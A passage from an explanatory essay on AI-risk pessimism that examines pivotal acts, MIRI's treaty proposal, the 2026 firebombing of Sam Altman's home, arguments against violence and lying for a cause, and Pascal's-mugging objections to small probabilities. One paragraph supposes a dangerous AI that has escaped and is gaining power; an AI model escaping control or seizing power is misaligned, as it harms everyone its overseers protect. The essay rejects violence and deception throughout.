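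The comparison with a key assumes that only a pivotal act can save humanity. If so, S, the chance of survival without one, is close to zero, and almost any chance of success beats it. Bensinger was not sure that this assumption is true. He gave distributed efforts like Critch's about a 2–5% chance of being how the future is saved, if it is saved, and the commenter he was arguing with gave pivotal acts about the same. Bensinger asked only that people be free to discuss both, because he thought even a 10% chance that humanity will need a pivotal act is too large to ignore. That is a good argument for studying the question openly, but a much weaker one for a company to prepare a pivotal act in secret, where nobody outside could correct its estimates. A participant in the discussion *Pivotal acts means something specific* would drop the term because it encourages heroic actions, which rarely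 make complex systems safer.

MIRI now wants governments to prevent anyone from building the kind of AI a pivotal act would need. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues believe that the legal bans and inspections in MIRI's sample treaty would be technically sufficient if countries adopted them today (*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, 2026). Yudkowsky told the *New York Times* that anything less than an effective treaty would be "a sad little consolation prize on the way to death" (quoted in The Decoder, *“If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies” researchers warn*).

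A treaty that many states enforce is close to what Critch meant by a distributed process, so MIRI's present policy addresses much of the 2022 criticism. The policy does not remove the need for force, as Soares acknowledges when he discusses air strikes on foreign data centers. But governments, rather than one company alone, would decide whether to use it, in public and under rules they had agreed on beforehand.

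### When a gamble is still worth taking

Many risky projects easily pass the break-even test because their failure would do little harm. Suppose the chance of survival is 2%, and a strange idea in alignment research would take a small team two years to pursue. If taking the team off other work would lower the chance of survival to 1.999%, the idea needs only about a 0.001% chance of saving the world to break even. Pessimists should be willing to back many such ideas, including ones that most experts think will fail, if no better project needs the same people.

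A gamble that could halve humanity's chances needs much better evidence. Its estimated chance of success should stay above the break-even point after being cut sharply, perhaps tenfold, and also when the proposer uses a less pessimistic figure for survival. In the 2% example, a claimed 5% would not be enough, but a claimed 20% might be. The proposer should have little to gain by waiting, and good reason to think failure would not lead to something worse than extinction. People who doubt that humanity is doomed should also have examined the plan, since they would bear the same risk.

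The case for a risky gamble is most plausible in an emergency. If a dangerous AI had already escaped and was gaining power by the hour, the chance of survival without drastic action might be near zero, and nobody would learn anything useful in time by waiting. There would also be no time for a vote. Governments could settle in advance who would decide and what that person could order, so that the choice didn't fall to whoever was most confident that day.

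## Whether likely failure loosens moral limits

If only survival counts, a lie or an assault passes the break-even test whenever it has a good enough chance of working. Most people would still refuse because they keep moral limits, which are rules against acts such as lying and violence that they don't reconsider case by case. Critics of the pessimists argue that nobody who truly expects extinction can keep such limits. The argument had circulated online for years, and it became a national dispute in April 2026 after someone attacked the home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive.

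### The attack and the argument it revived

Early on April 10, someone threw a firebomb at Sam Altman's house in San Francisco, setting an outside gate on fire but injuring no one, according to the Associated Press report *Meet the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman* (Lozano and Oyekanmi, 2026). Police arrested a 20-year-old Texan who had allegedly gone on to threaten OpenAI's headquarters. He was carrying a document that discussed "our impending extinction". Its writer said that anyone who urged others to kill had to show he was sincere by leading by example.

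Prosecutors charged the man with attempted murder (Bloomberg, *Texas Man Charged With Attempted Murder of Sam Altman*, 2026), and he pleaded not guilty. His lawyer said in July that he had been suffering from acute psychosis (ABC7 San Francisco, *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home*, 2026). The protest groups Pause AI and Stop AI condemned the violence and said he had never been a member of either (Goldman, *Pause AI and Stop AI*, 2026). He had posted 34 messages on Pause AI's public forum, none of them an explicit call to violence.

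Blame reached the pessimists within days. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) quoted a White House figure who said "doomers" should look at what they had "helped incite". Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, called the attack the "logical outcome" of the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, as Wright (2026) notes in *Why Altman (and AI) is under attack*. The reasoning behind such remarks goes roughly like this:

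1. Pessimists say that AI will probably kill everyone.
2. If they are right, any act that might stop it is justified.
3. So pessimists must either endorse violence or not mean what they say.

Dossier's *AI Doomers Built a Radical Ideology* bases the second step on utilitarianism, the view that people should do whatever has the best consequences overall. Dossier argues that greater harms can justify more extreme responses, so the pessimists' ideology has "no logical ceiling on justified action". Dossier grants that their condemnations of violence seem sincere, but asks what they will do if democracy proves too slow. Other critics accuse pessimists of bluffing. Mowshowitz's *Political Violence Is Never Acceptable* (2026) collects examples, including one writer who called pessimists cowards with no beliefs worth dying or killing for, and another who told them to have the courage of their convictions.

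The document police found, if the suspect wrote it, shares these critics' assumption that people prove their sincerity by violence.

Some critics go further and treat the ugly conclusion as a reason to reject the first step, or to stop people from saying it. But a belief isn't false because someone might use it to defend a crime. The critics' reasoning would also apply to people they aren't criticizing. Platformer's *Sam Altman’s second thoughts* quotes Altman's own earlier phrase, "the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity", and by that reasoning he must either have endorsed violence or not meant what he wrote.

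The second step requires both that violence could stop AI and that a large enough danger overrides moral limits. Yudkowsky mostly argues against the first claim.

### Refusing to sell ethics for a failing plan

In his 2022 essay on dignity, Yudkowsky imagines a questioner who keeps proposing to set ethics aside for the sake of the world. He replies that the proposal might be worth arguing about if the world were actually going to be saved, but asks why anyone would break their moral rules and then die anyway. "My ethics aren't for sale at the price point of failure," he writes. He concludes that he is a relatively safe person to be around when everything looks likely to fail.

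The critics think that people with less to lose have less reason to restrain themselves. Yudkowsky looks instead at what they would gain by breaking a moral rule. Someone who tells a serious lie to raise humanity's chance of survival from 1% to 1.001% has given up their honesty, and everyone still dies in nearly 99% of cases.

However, a low chance of survival doesn't show that every available act achieves little. Someone who puts survival at 0.1% would gain a great deal from a ruthless plan with a 20% chance of success, if such a plan existed. Yudkowsky therefore needs a separate reason to think that ruthless plans fail, and his reason is that the people who propose them overlook some of the consequences. Someone who proposes robbing a bank to help the poor counts the money but may not consider the cost of insuring banks, the chance of getting caught, or what happens to a society where people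 rob banks for good causes. Yudkowsky thinks some people notice these effects without prompting, and advises everyone else to stop calculating and ask whether the behavior is good or bad.

He says he mostly expects to "play nice" because no other option will be worth taking, but he asks readers not to take the essay as a promise to do so.

One commenter rejected this. They thought people should adopt strategies that break moral rules for a gain of as little as 1 in 100,000 in the chance of success. The figure isn't absurd, since cutting the risk to eight billion people by that much would save 80,000 lives on average. But others pointed out in reply that people usually misjudge such small gains and often get the sign wrong. An act might add 1 in 100,000 to the chance of survival but also have a 1-in-1,000 chance of discrediting everyone who works on the problem and lowering the chance of survival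 by two percentage points. The expected loss would then be 2 in 100,000, twice the gain, and nobody could rule out a side effect that unlikely. In the same thread, someone hoping to gain a few years by drastic means conceded that the odds were low and admitted to not being well calibrated on probabilities below 1%.

### The case for law and against private violence

Yudkowsky returned to the subject soon after the attack, in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (2026). He starts from MIRI's position that a ban on superintelligence has to cover every country, and that stopping one person or company would be far from enough. If Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, tried to shut it down, Google would replace him. If Google gave up AI research, its researchers would go to other companies. If a government ruined one developer, its rivals would buy the chips it no longer needed. No single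 researcher is indispensable either, because somebody else would make another advance a few months later.

Activists in other causes can often make progress in proportion to their effort. Someone who prevents one coal-fired power station, for example, keeps some carbon dioxide out of the air. But Yudkowsky argues that stopping 5% of AI research would only make everyone die slightly later, rather than save 5% of the people.

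A delay would still have some value, though. One commenter pointed out that closing a leading laboratory might give people months to pass laws or find better alignment methods, and MIRI's own case for a halt depends on the value of extra time. Yudkowsky's point about replacement shows that an attack couldn't be enough to save humanity, but to show that it would do more harm than good, he also has to count the harm it would cause.

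The main harm from abandoning moral limits is the loss of public support. Yudkowsky says that movements which throw away their morals lose the sympathy of the public and politicians, and then fail. A treaty depends on both. Suppose an attack delayed superintelligence by a month, which raised the chance of survival by 0.02 percentage points, but also lowered the chance of a treaty from 5% to 4.9%. If a treaty would raise the chance of survival by 50 points, the lower chance of getting one would reduce survival by 0.05 points, more than the delay added. The numbers are invented, but a small loss of political support can easily outweigh the benefit of a short delay.

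Yudkowsky gives further evidence that violence hurts his side. Some supporters of rapid AI development had been taunting pessimists for not turning violent, and he infers that these supporters expected to benefit from violence. This is weaker evidence than he suggests, since people also taunt for fun. A reader pointed out to him that at least one of the posts he displayed was a joke making the same point as his essay.

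Desperation doesn't loosen moral limits. Yudkowsky asks how sure a parent must be that their child has terminal cancer before they start killing puppies. No degree of certainty is enough, because killing puppies doesn't cure cancer. A commenter who agreed with him thought the comparison wouldn't reach the people who most need to hear it, because a would-be attacker believes the victim is helping to cause the disaster. The commenter's closer comparison was a parent who attacks cigarette smokers. That parent is right that smoking is connected with cancer but badly wrong about what the attack would achieve.

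Yudkowsky also asks his critics whether, if they read that he had been arrested for attacking an AI company, they would conclude that superintelligence would never arrive. They plainly wouldn't. RealClearMarkets' *From Discord to Molotov Cocktails* (2026) blames "doomers" for the attack on Altman's home but also calls it a "surely futile" way to stop AI. Anyone who considers such attacks futile has no grounds for claiming that sincere pessimists would commit them. Yudkowsky compares AI pessimists to people in 1945 who expected nuclear weapons to spread until somebody used them. Those people built coalitions and, eventually, an international system to slow the spread, rather than attacking the owners of uranium mines to show how worried they were.

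Yudkowsky acknowledges that this system rests on force too, and begins the essay by observing that even taxes depend on the threat of a gun. But in a well-run state, people can learn the rules and who enforces them, and can avoid force by paying, whereas private violence may come from anyone, for reasons nobody can learn in advance. Under the treaty he wants, governments would gather the specialized chips into a limited number of supervised data centers. A country that built a secret one would receive a clear warning and, if diplomacy failed, a strike with conventional weapons. Yudkowsky wants Altman to face the same law against building superintelligence as everyone else, and no other threat of violence.

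Several readers doubted that this contrast separates states from private individuals. One, who lives in Russia, described laws so broad that everyone breaks them, which lets officials punish whomever they like. Another pointed to the English Civil War, when Parliament used force against a king who was violating established rules. Yudkowsky limits his claim to well-run states, and he concedes that a predictable law can still be very unjust. Predictability alone therefore can't justify a treaty that would bind countries that never signed it. Governments must also be able to examine the evidence in public, hear objections and reverse a mistake. A lone attacker offers none of these safeguards, and whoever acts alone is often the person with the least accurate estimate, as the unilateralist's curse predicts.

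Dossier asks what pessimists should do if governments refuse to act, and that question still needs an answer. When a reader asked something similar, another replied that defeating the American and Chinese militaries would be far harder than getting legislation passed. On this view, if legislation fails, humanity probably dies, and private violence would not have prevented it. Pessimists can accept that conclusion without contradicting themselves.

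### If an unethical act would work

Garry's List, a site critical of the pessimists, quotes Yudkowsky's headline test and complains that he never says "because violence is wrong". Mowshowitz's partial reply is that pessimists argue about effectiveness because people dispute it, while nearly everyone already agrees that violence is immoral. He himself says violence would be immoral even if it worked. The complaint still has some force, because an argument that violence doesn't work restrains only people who accept it, and someone planning an attack has usually persuaded themselves that theirs is the exception.

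In *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)* (2008), Yudkowsky addresses that kind of self-persuasion. He argues that human brains are "corrupted hardware" because people evolved to seize power for themselves while sincerely believing they were helping the tribe. A bad plan can therefore feel just like a good one. He proposes the strange-sounding rule that, for the good of the tribe, people should not cheat to seize power even when doing so would benefit the tribe. He avoids saying "when it seems to benefit the tribe" because people would answer that in their case it really would.

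*Ethical Injunctions* (2008) compares moral rules to a safety device in an unfinished AI. If a faulty goal system concluded that it should do something monstrous, its designers would want it to shut down automatically, with no chance to recalculate. A person who concludes that they ought to murder an innocent should likewise suspect their reasoning.

An invented example shows how such a rule can be useful even when only survival counts. Suppose that on 1,000 occasions someone becomes convinced that a terrible act would help save the world, and is right on 10 of them. The act raises the chance of survival by one percentage point when they are right and lowers it by 0.05 points when they are wrong. Acting every time would lower survival by an average of about 0.04 points per occasion, even though each success helps twenty times as much as each mistake hurts. Following a rule against acting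 avoids that loss, and nobody has to identify the 10 cases where the act would help.

Raising the stakes can't justify the policy of acting, because it increases the harm from mistakes in the same proportion as the benefit from successes. Mowshowitz quotes Soares as saying after the attack that "high stakes don't transform bad strategies into good ones."

The rule could fail if the person in the example were right on 100 of the 1,000 occasions, because acting would then raise the chance of survival on average. Yudkowsky defends the rule by arguing that people can't establish that they are so reliable, because everyone who is fooling themselves feels reliable too. He argues similarly about the philosopher's puzzle in which murdering one person will certainly save five. He says the murder might be right for a mind without the human tendency to deceive itself, but no human can have the certainty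 that the puzzle assumes. When readers asked in 2026 whether he would favor terrorism if it worked, he denied having said so and referred them to the 2008 essay.

Unlike his rule, a firm moral limit doesn't depend on facts about human error. Someone who thinks it is simply wrong to kill an innocent person will refuse even if the killing is sure to achieve its aim. If one murder really were the only way to prevent extinction, they would let everyone die. Many philosophers who take moral rules seriously find this too much to accept. They hold that a rule gives way once the harm of keeping it passes some threshold, and extinction is about as strong a candidate for such a harm as any.

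Even then, the person considering the act would need to know that it would work and that nothing less harmful would. No proposal for private violence against AI companies comes close to meeting that standard. All three approaches therefore forbid it in practice, but they differ in how easily a clever argument can defeat them. The argument from ineffectiveness is the easiest to defeat, because it gives people a reason to look for something that works. Under Yudkowsky's 2008 rule, they should distrust what they find.

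A plain moral statement also reassures people in a way that an argument about consequences can't. One commenter on *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* observed that ordinary listeners become uneasy when they hear a long argument that terrorism wouldn't work instead of a simple statement that it is wrong, because they suspect the speaker might reach a different conclusion tomorrow. The commenter suspected that ordinary morality still applies in extreme situations for good reason, because the end of the world is when people most need to trust one another.

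### Whether violent movements win less often

Yudkowsky says that, statistically, nonviolent movements achieve their goals more often, especially in countries with working police forces. He gives no figures, and several readers asked for them. The best-known figures are in *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), by the political scientists Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan. They examined 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006 and found that about 53% of the nonviolent ones succeeded, compared with 26% of the violent ones.

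The gap doesn't prove that nonviolence causes success, because people may turn to violence where every method is likely to fail. Suppose campaigns succeed 60% of the time against weak governments and 20% of the time against strong ones, whatever tactics they use. If 80% of nonviolent campaigns but only 20% of violent ones face weak governments, nonviolent campaigns will succeed 52% of the time and violent ones 28%. That is almost the gap Chenoweth and Stephan found, even though tactics have no effect in this example. They did adjust for differences between countries, but nobody can assign tactics to movements at random.

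Success has also become rarer. Chenoweth reported in 2020 that fewer than 34% of nonviolent revolutions and about 8% of violent ones had succeeded since 2010. Other researchers have questioned the two categories, since a largely peaceful movement may include riots. Mohammad Ali Kadivar and Neil Ketchley studied 103 undemocratic countries between 1990 and 2004 and found that riots made political liberalization more likely. But Chenoweth and Kurt Schock found that large nonviolent campaigns often succeeded despite armed groups fighting for the same cause, and that those groups were seldom the reason for the success.

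Evidence from the United States is closer to the pessimists' situation. Omar Wasow studied Black-led protests in the 1960s and found that nearby nonviolent protests moved white voters toward the Democrats, while violent ones moved them toward the Republicans. A movement that needs votes for a treaty should worry that violence could turn voters against it in a similar way.

One reader of Yudkowsky's essay had reviewed research on protests. They were 90% confident that peaceful protests work and 80% confident that violent ones don't, but gave only a 40% chance that violence backfires. Another reader thought the data were too poor for that much confidence. The reviewer replied that 80% isn't very confident, because one perfectly conducted study that barely reached statistical significance could justify it. They also admitted finding no good direct evidence on movements that mix peaceful and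 violent protest.

A more skeptical commenter thought the whole literature was biased, because violent groups that win can rewrite the history or frighten people out of calling them violent, and because few academics want to publish a paper showing that violence works. As an example of violence going unpunished, the commenter noted that former members of the Weathermen, an American group that carried out bombings in the 1970s, later held university posts. Someone else replied that their careers don't show whether the group got closer to its goals.

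The bias is plausible, but correcting for it wouldn't help the critics' argument much. Most of the successes skeptics cite involve crowds or armies trying to overthrow a government. Pessimists need several rival governments to agree on a treaty and keep enforcing it for decades. A few people attacking executives can't produce that agreement and could make officials less willing to meet the people asking for it, which is a stronger argument against such attacks than any general success rate.

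### Lying to save the world

Lying is a harder test than violence because lies often work, at least for a while. Someone raising money for alignment research might raise much more by claiming a 20% chance of success than by admitting to 1%. In the essay on dignity, the imagined questioner suggests lying to keep the public calm and out of the way, and to win resources from supporters who overestimate the chance of success.

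Yudkowsky objects that if good people lie, their words stop carrying information, and they can no longer coordinate with outsiders or with one another. Suppose officials think there is a 10% chance that a new AI system is dangerous. Honest researchers would warn them about 90% of dangerous systems and 10% of safe ones, so a warning should raise the officials' estimate to 50%. If the researchers also warned about half of the safe systems because warnings bring in money, a warning should raise the estimate to only 17%. Likewise, the public would learn nothing from experts' reassurance if the experts would say that everything was fine whether or not it was.

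Deception would do the most damage if the unexpected chance of survival that pessimists are waiting for appeared. Yudkowsky argues that many people would then have to understand the situation quickly and act together. Anyone who had spent years deceiving the public would first have to undo the deception, and people would have little reason to believe the new story.

Yudkowsky's plan for lawful force also depends on honesty, because a threat can prevent a war only if the other side believes it. His example is Hitler, who he says misread Britain's polite warnings over Poland in 1939 as weakness. A reader's correction to this history strengthens the point. Hitler's foreign minister had convinced himself that Britain was bluffing, and the German embassy in London supplied translations from pro-appeasement newspapers, which made the British public look less willing to fight than it was.

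These arguments don't rule out secrecy. A research team that doesn't publish its methods, as Yudkowsky once recommended, isn't deceiving anyone unless it lies about what it is doing. The arguments are also weaker against a lie that nobody would ever discover, since it may not affect trust and the liar may be right that the money will do some good. The 2008 rule covers this case, because people are poor judges of which lies will stay hidden, especially when they want the money.

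Yudkowsky acknowledged in his essay on dignity that honesty has its own risks for people who believe something frightening. Wright argues that writers aren't morally responsible for crimes they never meant to encourage, but that it is still reasonable to ask which kinds of speech make crimes more likely. The dispute in 2026 often mixed these two questions together. Wright adds that the attacker may have been motivated as much by seeing wealthy people block regulation as by anything Yudkowsky wrote.

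More specifically, Mowshowitz advises people who believe that superintelligence would kill everyone to say so and give their probability. He says they should not call AI developers murderers or evil, even if they think the description is accurate, because doing so adds anger without making the danger clearer.

Honesty also determines how credible a condemnation of violence is. After the attack, some critics dismissed every such statement as public relations. Pessimists can reply that they have said the same thing for years, even when they were ridiculed for it. If they were known to lie whenever they thought survival was at stake, the critics would be right to ignore them.

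## Whether a few-percent chance is too small to act on

A pessimist who works on a route while admitting that it has only a 2% chance of saving humanity may seem to be letting the high stakes make up for the low odds. Critics call this a Pascal's mugging, after a thought experiment in which a man is persuaded by similar arithmetic to give his wallet to an unarmed stranger.

### The wager and the mugging

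The 17th-century mathematician Blaise Pascal argued that people who are unsure whether God exists should bet that he does. Living a religious life takes finite effort and gives them a chance of infinite happiness. Any chance of an infinite gain has an infinite expected value, so Pascal, in *The Wager*, concluded that "there is no time to hesitate". The usual objection is that there are many possible gods, including one who lets only atheists into heaven. They all offer infinite happiness but require incompatible behavior, and the argument gives no reason to prefer one over another.

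*Pascal's Mugging* (Yudkowsky, 2007) replaces the infinite payoff in Pascal's wager with a very large finite one. A stranger demands five dollars and threatens otherwise to use magic powers to simulate and kill 3^^^^3 people. Even 3^^^3 is a tower of exponents, 3 to the power of 3 to the power of 3 and so on, about 7.6 trillion layers high, and 3^^^^3 is incomparably larger. Hardly anyone would believe the threat, but even if its probability were a decimal point followed by as many zeros as the Bible has letters and then a 1, the expected number of deaths would still be unimaginably large.

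Some readers answered that the stranger could just as easily kill people because he had received the money, so the two possibilities cancel out like the rival gods. But they would have to cancel exactly. Another reader pointed out that people keep their word more often than chance would predict, and with so many lives at stake, even a slight imbalance in that direction would favor paying. Yudkowsky wrote that he would sooner question his grasp of rationality than pay, but that he had no satisfactory solution.

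Bostrom (2009), in *Pascal's mugging*, turned the problem into a dialogue. A mugger who has forgotten his gun offers Pascal a deal instead. The ten livres in Pascal's wallet are worth one happy day to him, and the mugger promises 1,000 quadrillion extra happy days in return. Pascal puts the chance that the mugger can and will deliver at 1 in 10 quadrillion. The expected gain is

(10¹⁸ × 10⁻¹⁶) − 1 = 99 happy days

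Pascal admits that he sees no flaw in the mathematics and hands over the wallet.

Earlier in the dialogue, Pascal had a better defense. He gave the mugger a 1-in-1,000 chance of paying back ten times the money, but a much lower chance of paying back 2,000 times as much. If the probability falls as fast as the promise grows, the mugger gains nothing by promising more. In *Pascal's Muggle* (2013), Yudkowsky considered a "leverage penalty" of this kind, under which the mugger's claim matters only in proportion to the evidence for it, however many lives the mugger mentions. Yudkowsky found the resulting state of mind odd but could not think of a better rule.

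The deal is absurd because the probability is tiny, and a large prize doesn't make a probability tiny. *The Pascal's Wager Fallacy Fallacy* (2009) describes how people confuse the two when they think about cryonics, which means freezing dead people in the hope of reviving them. They notice that the payoff is large, infer that the argument would work even if the chance were tiny, and conclude that the chance must be tiny. Someone who dismisses work on AI risk merely because its supporters talk about the whole future of humanity makes the same mistake.

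### Which probability has to be tiny

The dispute involves at least three probabilities: the chance of disaster, the chance that a particular route prevents it, and the chance that one person's effort changes the outcome, called the difference-making probability. A pessimist might put them at 95%, 2% and two in a million. People who accuse each other of miscalculating are often talking about different probabilities.

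Ozy Brennan's *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager* (2026) defends concern about AI on the grounds that the chance of disaster is not tiny. Brennan reports asking people who work in AI safety how likely humanity is to go extinct within a decade. They gave figures such as 10%, 20% and 50%, and never one in a sextillion. Brennan's own guess is perhaps 1%, about the chance that someone has red hair, and people reason about chances like that all the time. A commenter who works in AI safety thought critics would do better to argue that a typical person can hardly affect the risk, however large it is.

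The fullest statement of that argument is Thornley's *AI safety can be a Pascal's mugging even if p(doom) is high* (April 2026). Thornley imagines that God will flip a coin at the end of time and send everyone to heaven if it lands heads and to hell if it lands tails. A stranger in an alley offers to make it land heads in exchange for your wallet. You find it absurdly unlikely that he can, but he replies that this can't be a Pascal's mugging because the chance of hell is 50%. That is plainly no reason to pay, because only the chance that paying would change the result matters. Thornley concludes that a high chance of doom is not enough by itself to rebut the charge that AI safety is a Pascal's mugging.

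In comments on *AI safety can be a Pascal's mugging even if p(doom) is high*, a skeptic complained that the post argued against a straw man, because everyone they knew who declined to fund AI safety was already worried about the chance of making a difference. Thornley replied that this was the point. Another reader said that the high chance of doom usually comes up when people discuss what governments should do. Thornley agreed that the argument from high risk works there, given the fairly safe premise that a government could do something about a high risk. Applying it to an individual requires assuming that if the risk is high, that person can probably avert it, which is much too doubtful to leave unstated.

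Thornley thinks individuals can pass the test, because most people are at most about four acquaintances away from a president or the head of an AI company. This is weak evidence, since billions of other people are about as close. One reader had a better reason for optimism. They had found policymakers and their staff fairly easy to meet and already suspicious of large technology companies.

Another reader asked whether voting, or looking for a breakthrough in cancer treatment, was also a Pascal's mugging. The reply was that cancer researchers have a decent chance of contributing to one of the several real advances made each year, and that voters help to maintain democracy whether or not they decide the result. The cancer comparison does fail for that reason, since medicine can make many small advances, while humanity either survives superhuman AI or doesn't. Voting is a closer comparison,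 because an election also has a single outcome, which each of its many voters has a very small chance of deciding.

A person can also be unsure how things will turn out without being able to change them. In a 2024 exchange, Soares said that physics had probably already settled humanity's fate, though nobody knew how. Someone asked why he didn't buy mosquito nets instead. They argued that if chance events over the past 50 years could hardly have altered the outcome, neither could Soares's birth or anything he had done since. Soares answered that his choices do matter in some of the worlds he considers possible, and that those worlds are his reason to act. The strength of that reason depends on how probable he thinks those worlds are.

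### Yudkowsky's test

Yudkowsky rejects Pascalian reasoning as firmly as his critics do. In *Being Half-Rational About Pascal's Wager is Even Worse* (2013), he wrote that people who organize their lives around winning an enormous prize at odds of 1 in 10,000 will almost certainly fail. By his test, reasoning is Pascalian if the entire route to a good outcome has a tiny chance and someone uses the size of the payoff to shut down any discussion of putting the next bit of effort elsewhere. Spending one more dollar on a route with a real chance isn't Pascalian just because that dollar has a tiny effect.

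Suppose $1 billion would raise a route's chance of success from 0% to 2%. On average, each dollar adds 2 in 100 billion, and a $100 gift adds 2 in a billion. Any large project that either succeeds or fails will have similarly small numbers if its budget is divided finely enough. A reader asked whether such a small chance made giving $100 to MIRI a mistake, and donated the money after Yudkowsky explained the test.

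The stranger in the alley still fails this test, because he is the whole route and his chance is tiny. Thornley and Yudkowsky disagree about routes that have a real chance and thousands of contributors. Someone can use the route-level test to judge whether a project deserves support from anybody, but not whether it needs theirs in particular. Yudkowsky accepts this, and says that people choosing between two such projects have to estimate what the next unit of effort would add to each. The result of his test also depends on how broadly someone defines the route. A hopeless scheme can pass if its supporters define the route as "AI safety", which has a better chance because of other people's work.

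Much of the 2013 essay warns against making probabilities tiny in order to ignore them. In the 1930s the physicist Leo Szilard wanted Enrico Fermi to take nuclear chain reactions seriously, but Fermi called them a "remote possibility", by which he meant 10%. Isidor Rabi, another physicist, replied that 10% is not remote if it means they may die of it. Yudkowsky thinks Fermi had no good reason for a figure as low as 10%. He suspects Fermi would have said 1% if he had foreseen Rabi's reply, and one in ten thousand if he had expected Rabi to object to 1% as well. Readers defended Fermi because nobody had yet shown that splitting uranium releases the neutrons a chain reaction needs. One added that physicists had been promising fusion power within 30 years since the mid-twentieth century.

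Yudkowsky's worry applies to any rule for ignoring small chances, since people can nearly always invent a small enough number. He rejects rules that would doom the planet if it were in danger, which would include a rule that everyone should treat their own effort as negligible.

Bensinger applied the same reasoning to a survival chance of 1 in 100, a figure he said he had picked arbitrarily. He was answering readers of the essay on dignity who wondered why anyone should keep trying. He wrote that it is sensible to ignore supervolcanoes and work on bioterrorism, a more plausible way for humanity to end, because the effort does more good there. He considered it very different to hear that humanity has a 1% chance and decide to play sudoku and watch Netflix until the end. He conceded that some chances are too small to act on, and that nobody should work hard to raise humanity's from one in 10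 to the power of 10¹⁰⁰ to five times that, but 1% is nowhere near that small.

### Acting on one in a million

*Thresholds for Pascal's Mugging?* (2025) remarks that people have argued a great deal about how to answer the mugger but very little about how small a probability must be to count as Pascalian. Gregory Lewis is one of the few to suggest a figure. In *Most*, small probabilities aren’t pascalian* (2022), he calls 1 in 10 billion reasonably Pascalian and 1 in 100 definitely not. He argues that the worry doesn't arise at one in a million or above, because people routinely take precautions against risks that small and nobody thinks them foolish.

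Suppose 10,000 people campaign for a treaty and together raise its chance of saving humanity by two percentage points. Each person's average contribution is 0.02/10,000, or two in a million. The table compares this with rough figures from Lewis.

| Case | Chances in a million | What the figure measures |
|---|---|---|
| An engine fails on a typical airline flight | 10 to 100 | How likely the problem is |
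| Crossing a road once without looking leads to serious injury | 8 | Almost entirely the effect of not looking |
| An average campaigner changes the outcome | 2 | The effect of one person |
| One vote decides an election with 10 million voters | 0.1 to 1 | The effect of one person |
| A planet-killing asteroid hits Earth this century | 0.1 to 1 | How likely the problem is |

The engine and asteroid rows give the chance of the problem, which is not the number Thornley asks about. One pilot's extra hour in a simulator or one astronomer's career changes the danger by much less. This helps Lewis's case, since people admire careful pilots even though their diligence will almost certainly never save a plane. But most of those pilots would do the work for the salary. Their example shows that a society is right to pay for small reductions in risk, but it is less useful to an unpaid campaigner deciding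 what to do with the next ten years.

Voting is the better comparison, and the average campaigner has at least twice the voter's chance of being decisive. The campaigner also gives up far more. If a career is 80,000 hours, a chance of two in a million works out to 1 in 40 billion per hour. That is below the level Lewis calls Pascalian, although the chance over the whole career is above it. Likewise, by Lewis's figures, someone who crossed one road a day without looking for 70 years would have about an 18% chance of serious injury. *Pascal Cuts Both Ways* puts the chance of a serious crash on a short drive at only about 1 in 100 million, and still recommends the seatbelt. Any fixed cutoff for single acts would therefore rule out sensible habits whose benefit on any one day is tiny. Lewis accepts this, and would count a risk if it reaches one in a million on at least one reasonable way of dividing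 it up.

The difference between the campaigner and Bostrom's Pascal is clearer in the payoff. A two-in-a-million chance of saving the eight billion people now alive is worth 16,000 lives on average. The case doesn't depend on septillions of future people, and nobody can make up for a poor probability estimate by naming a larger payoff. If the two-in-a-million estimate is a hundred times too high, the average is still 160 lives, which would be a lot for one person to save over a career.

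But the estimate could be more than a hundred times too high. One of Lewis's readers estimated their own effect by multiplying five quantities, each uncertain by a factor of ten. If all five are too high by that much, the result is 100,000 times too high, and an error that large would reduce the campaigner's 16,000 lives to 0.16. If the errors are independent and equally likely to be high or low, they partly cancel, and a typical combined error is closer to a factor of 170. An overestimate of that size would leave about 90 lives.

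In a comment on the essay, the philosopher Richard Chappell argued that even a one-in-a-trillion chance isn't Pascalian if it comes from a well-tested model, as it might for asteroids, and that the suspicious probabilities are the ones somebody more or less made up. Lewis preferred to lower the estimate to account for the doubt, by a factor of a hundred or more if necessary, and then take the lower figure at face value. Lewis's method is better for comparing routes, because every estimate about AI is partly made up and Chappell's test would make them all suspect.

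Some people accept this arithmetic and still refuse to act on such small chances. One critic said they would not devote their life to a religion for a 50-in-a-million chance that it was right and that their devotion made the difference, even if the reward was infinite bliss, and that a career in AI safety felt the same. When someone asked whether they would also turn down a lottery ticket with a 1-in-20,000 chance of winning and a good expected return, the critic replied that a ticket or a vote takes very little, whereas a career uses up most of the good a person can do. Formal theories that discount small chances try to make that attitude precise.

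### When the average misleads

The campaigner's two in a million is an average over 10,000 people, and the next person could add much more or less. The average and the next person's contribution are equal if everyone's work adds the same amount. They are also equal if success needs an unknown minimum number of people, with every number equally likely. Suppose there is a 2% chance that a campaign of up to 10,000 people can win a treaty, and that, if it can, the number needed is equally likely to be anything from 1 to 10,000. Each person, including the last to join, then has a two-in-a-million chance of making the difference.

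Now suppose everyone knows that a campaign needs exactly 6,000 people to win, and 10,000 have firmly committed. Together they still add two percentage points, but the next volunteer adds nothing. If the others' turnout is instead uncertain and centered on 6,000, with a standard deviation of 50, one more person has about a 0.8% chance of completing the number. Multiplying that by 2% gives 160 in a million, eighty times the average of two in a million per person. A single vote is more likely to decide a close election for the same reason.

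Many philosophers hold that people should do their part in problems like climate change because every such problem has a threshold and joining in maximizes expected value. In *Consequentialism and Collective Action*, Hedden argues that some of these problems have no threshold, and that in some that do, expected value can't settle whether to join in.

Diminishing returns are a more ordinary problem. A reader commenting on *Expected ethical value of a career in AI safety* objected to dividing the field's chance of averting disaster by the number of people in it, because 500 people seem to have much more than half the chance that 1,000 would. If the campaign's two-percentage-point effect grows with the logarithm of its size, the 10,000th person raises the chance by only about 0.2 in a million, a ninth of the average per person.

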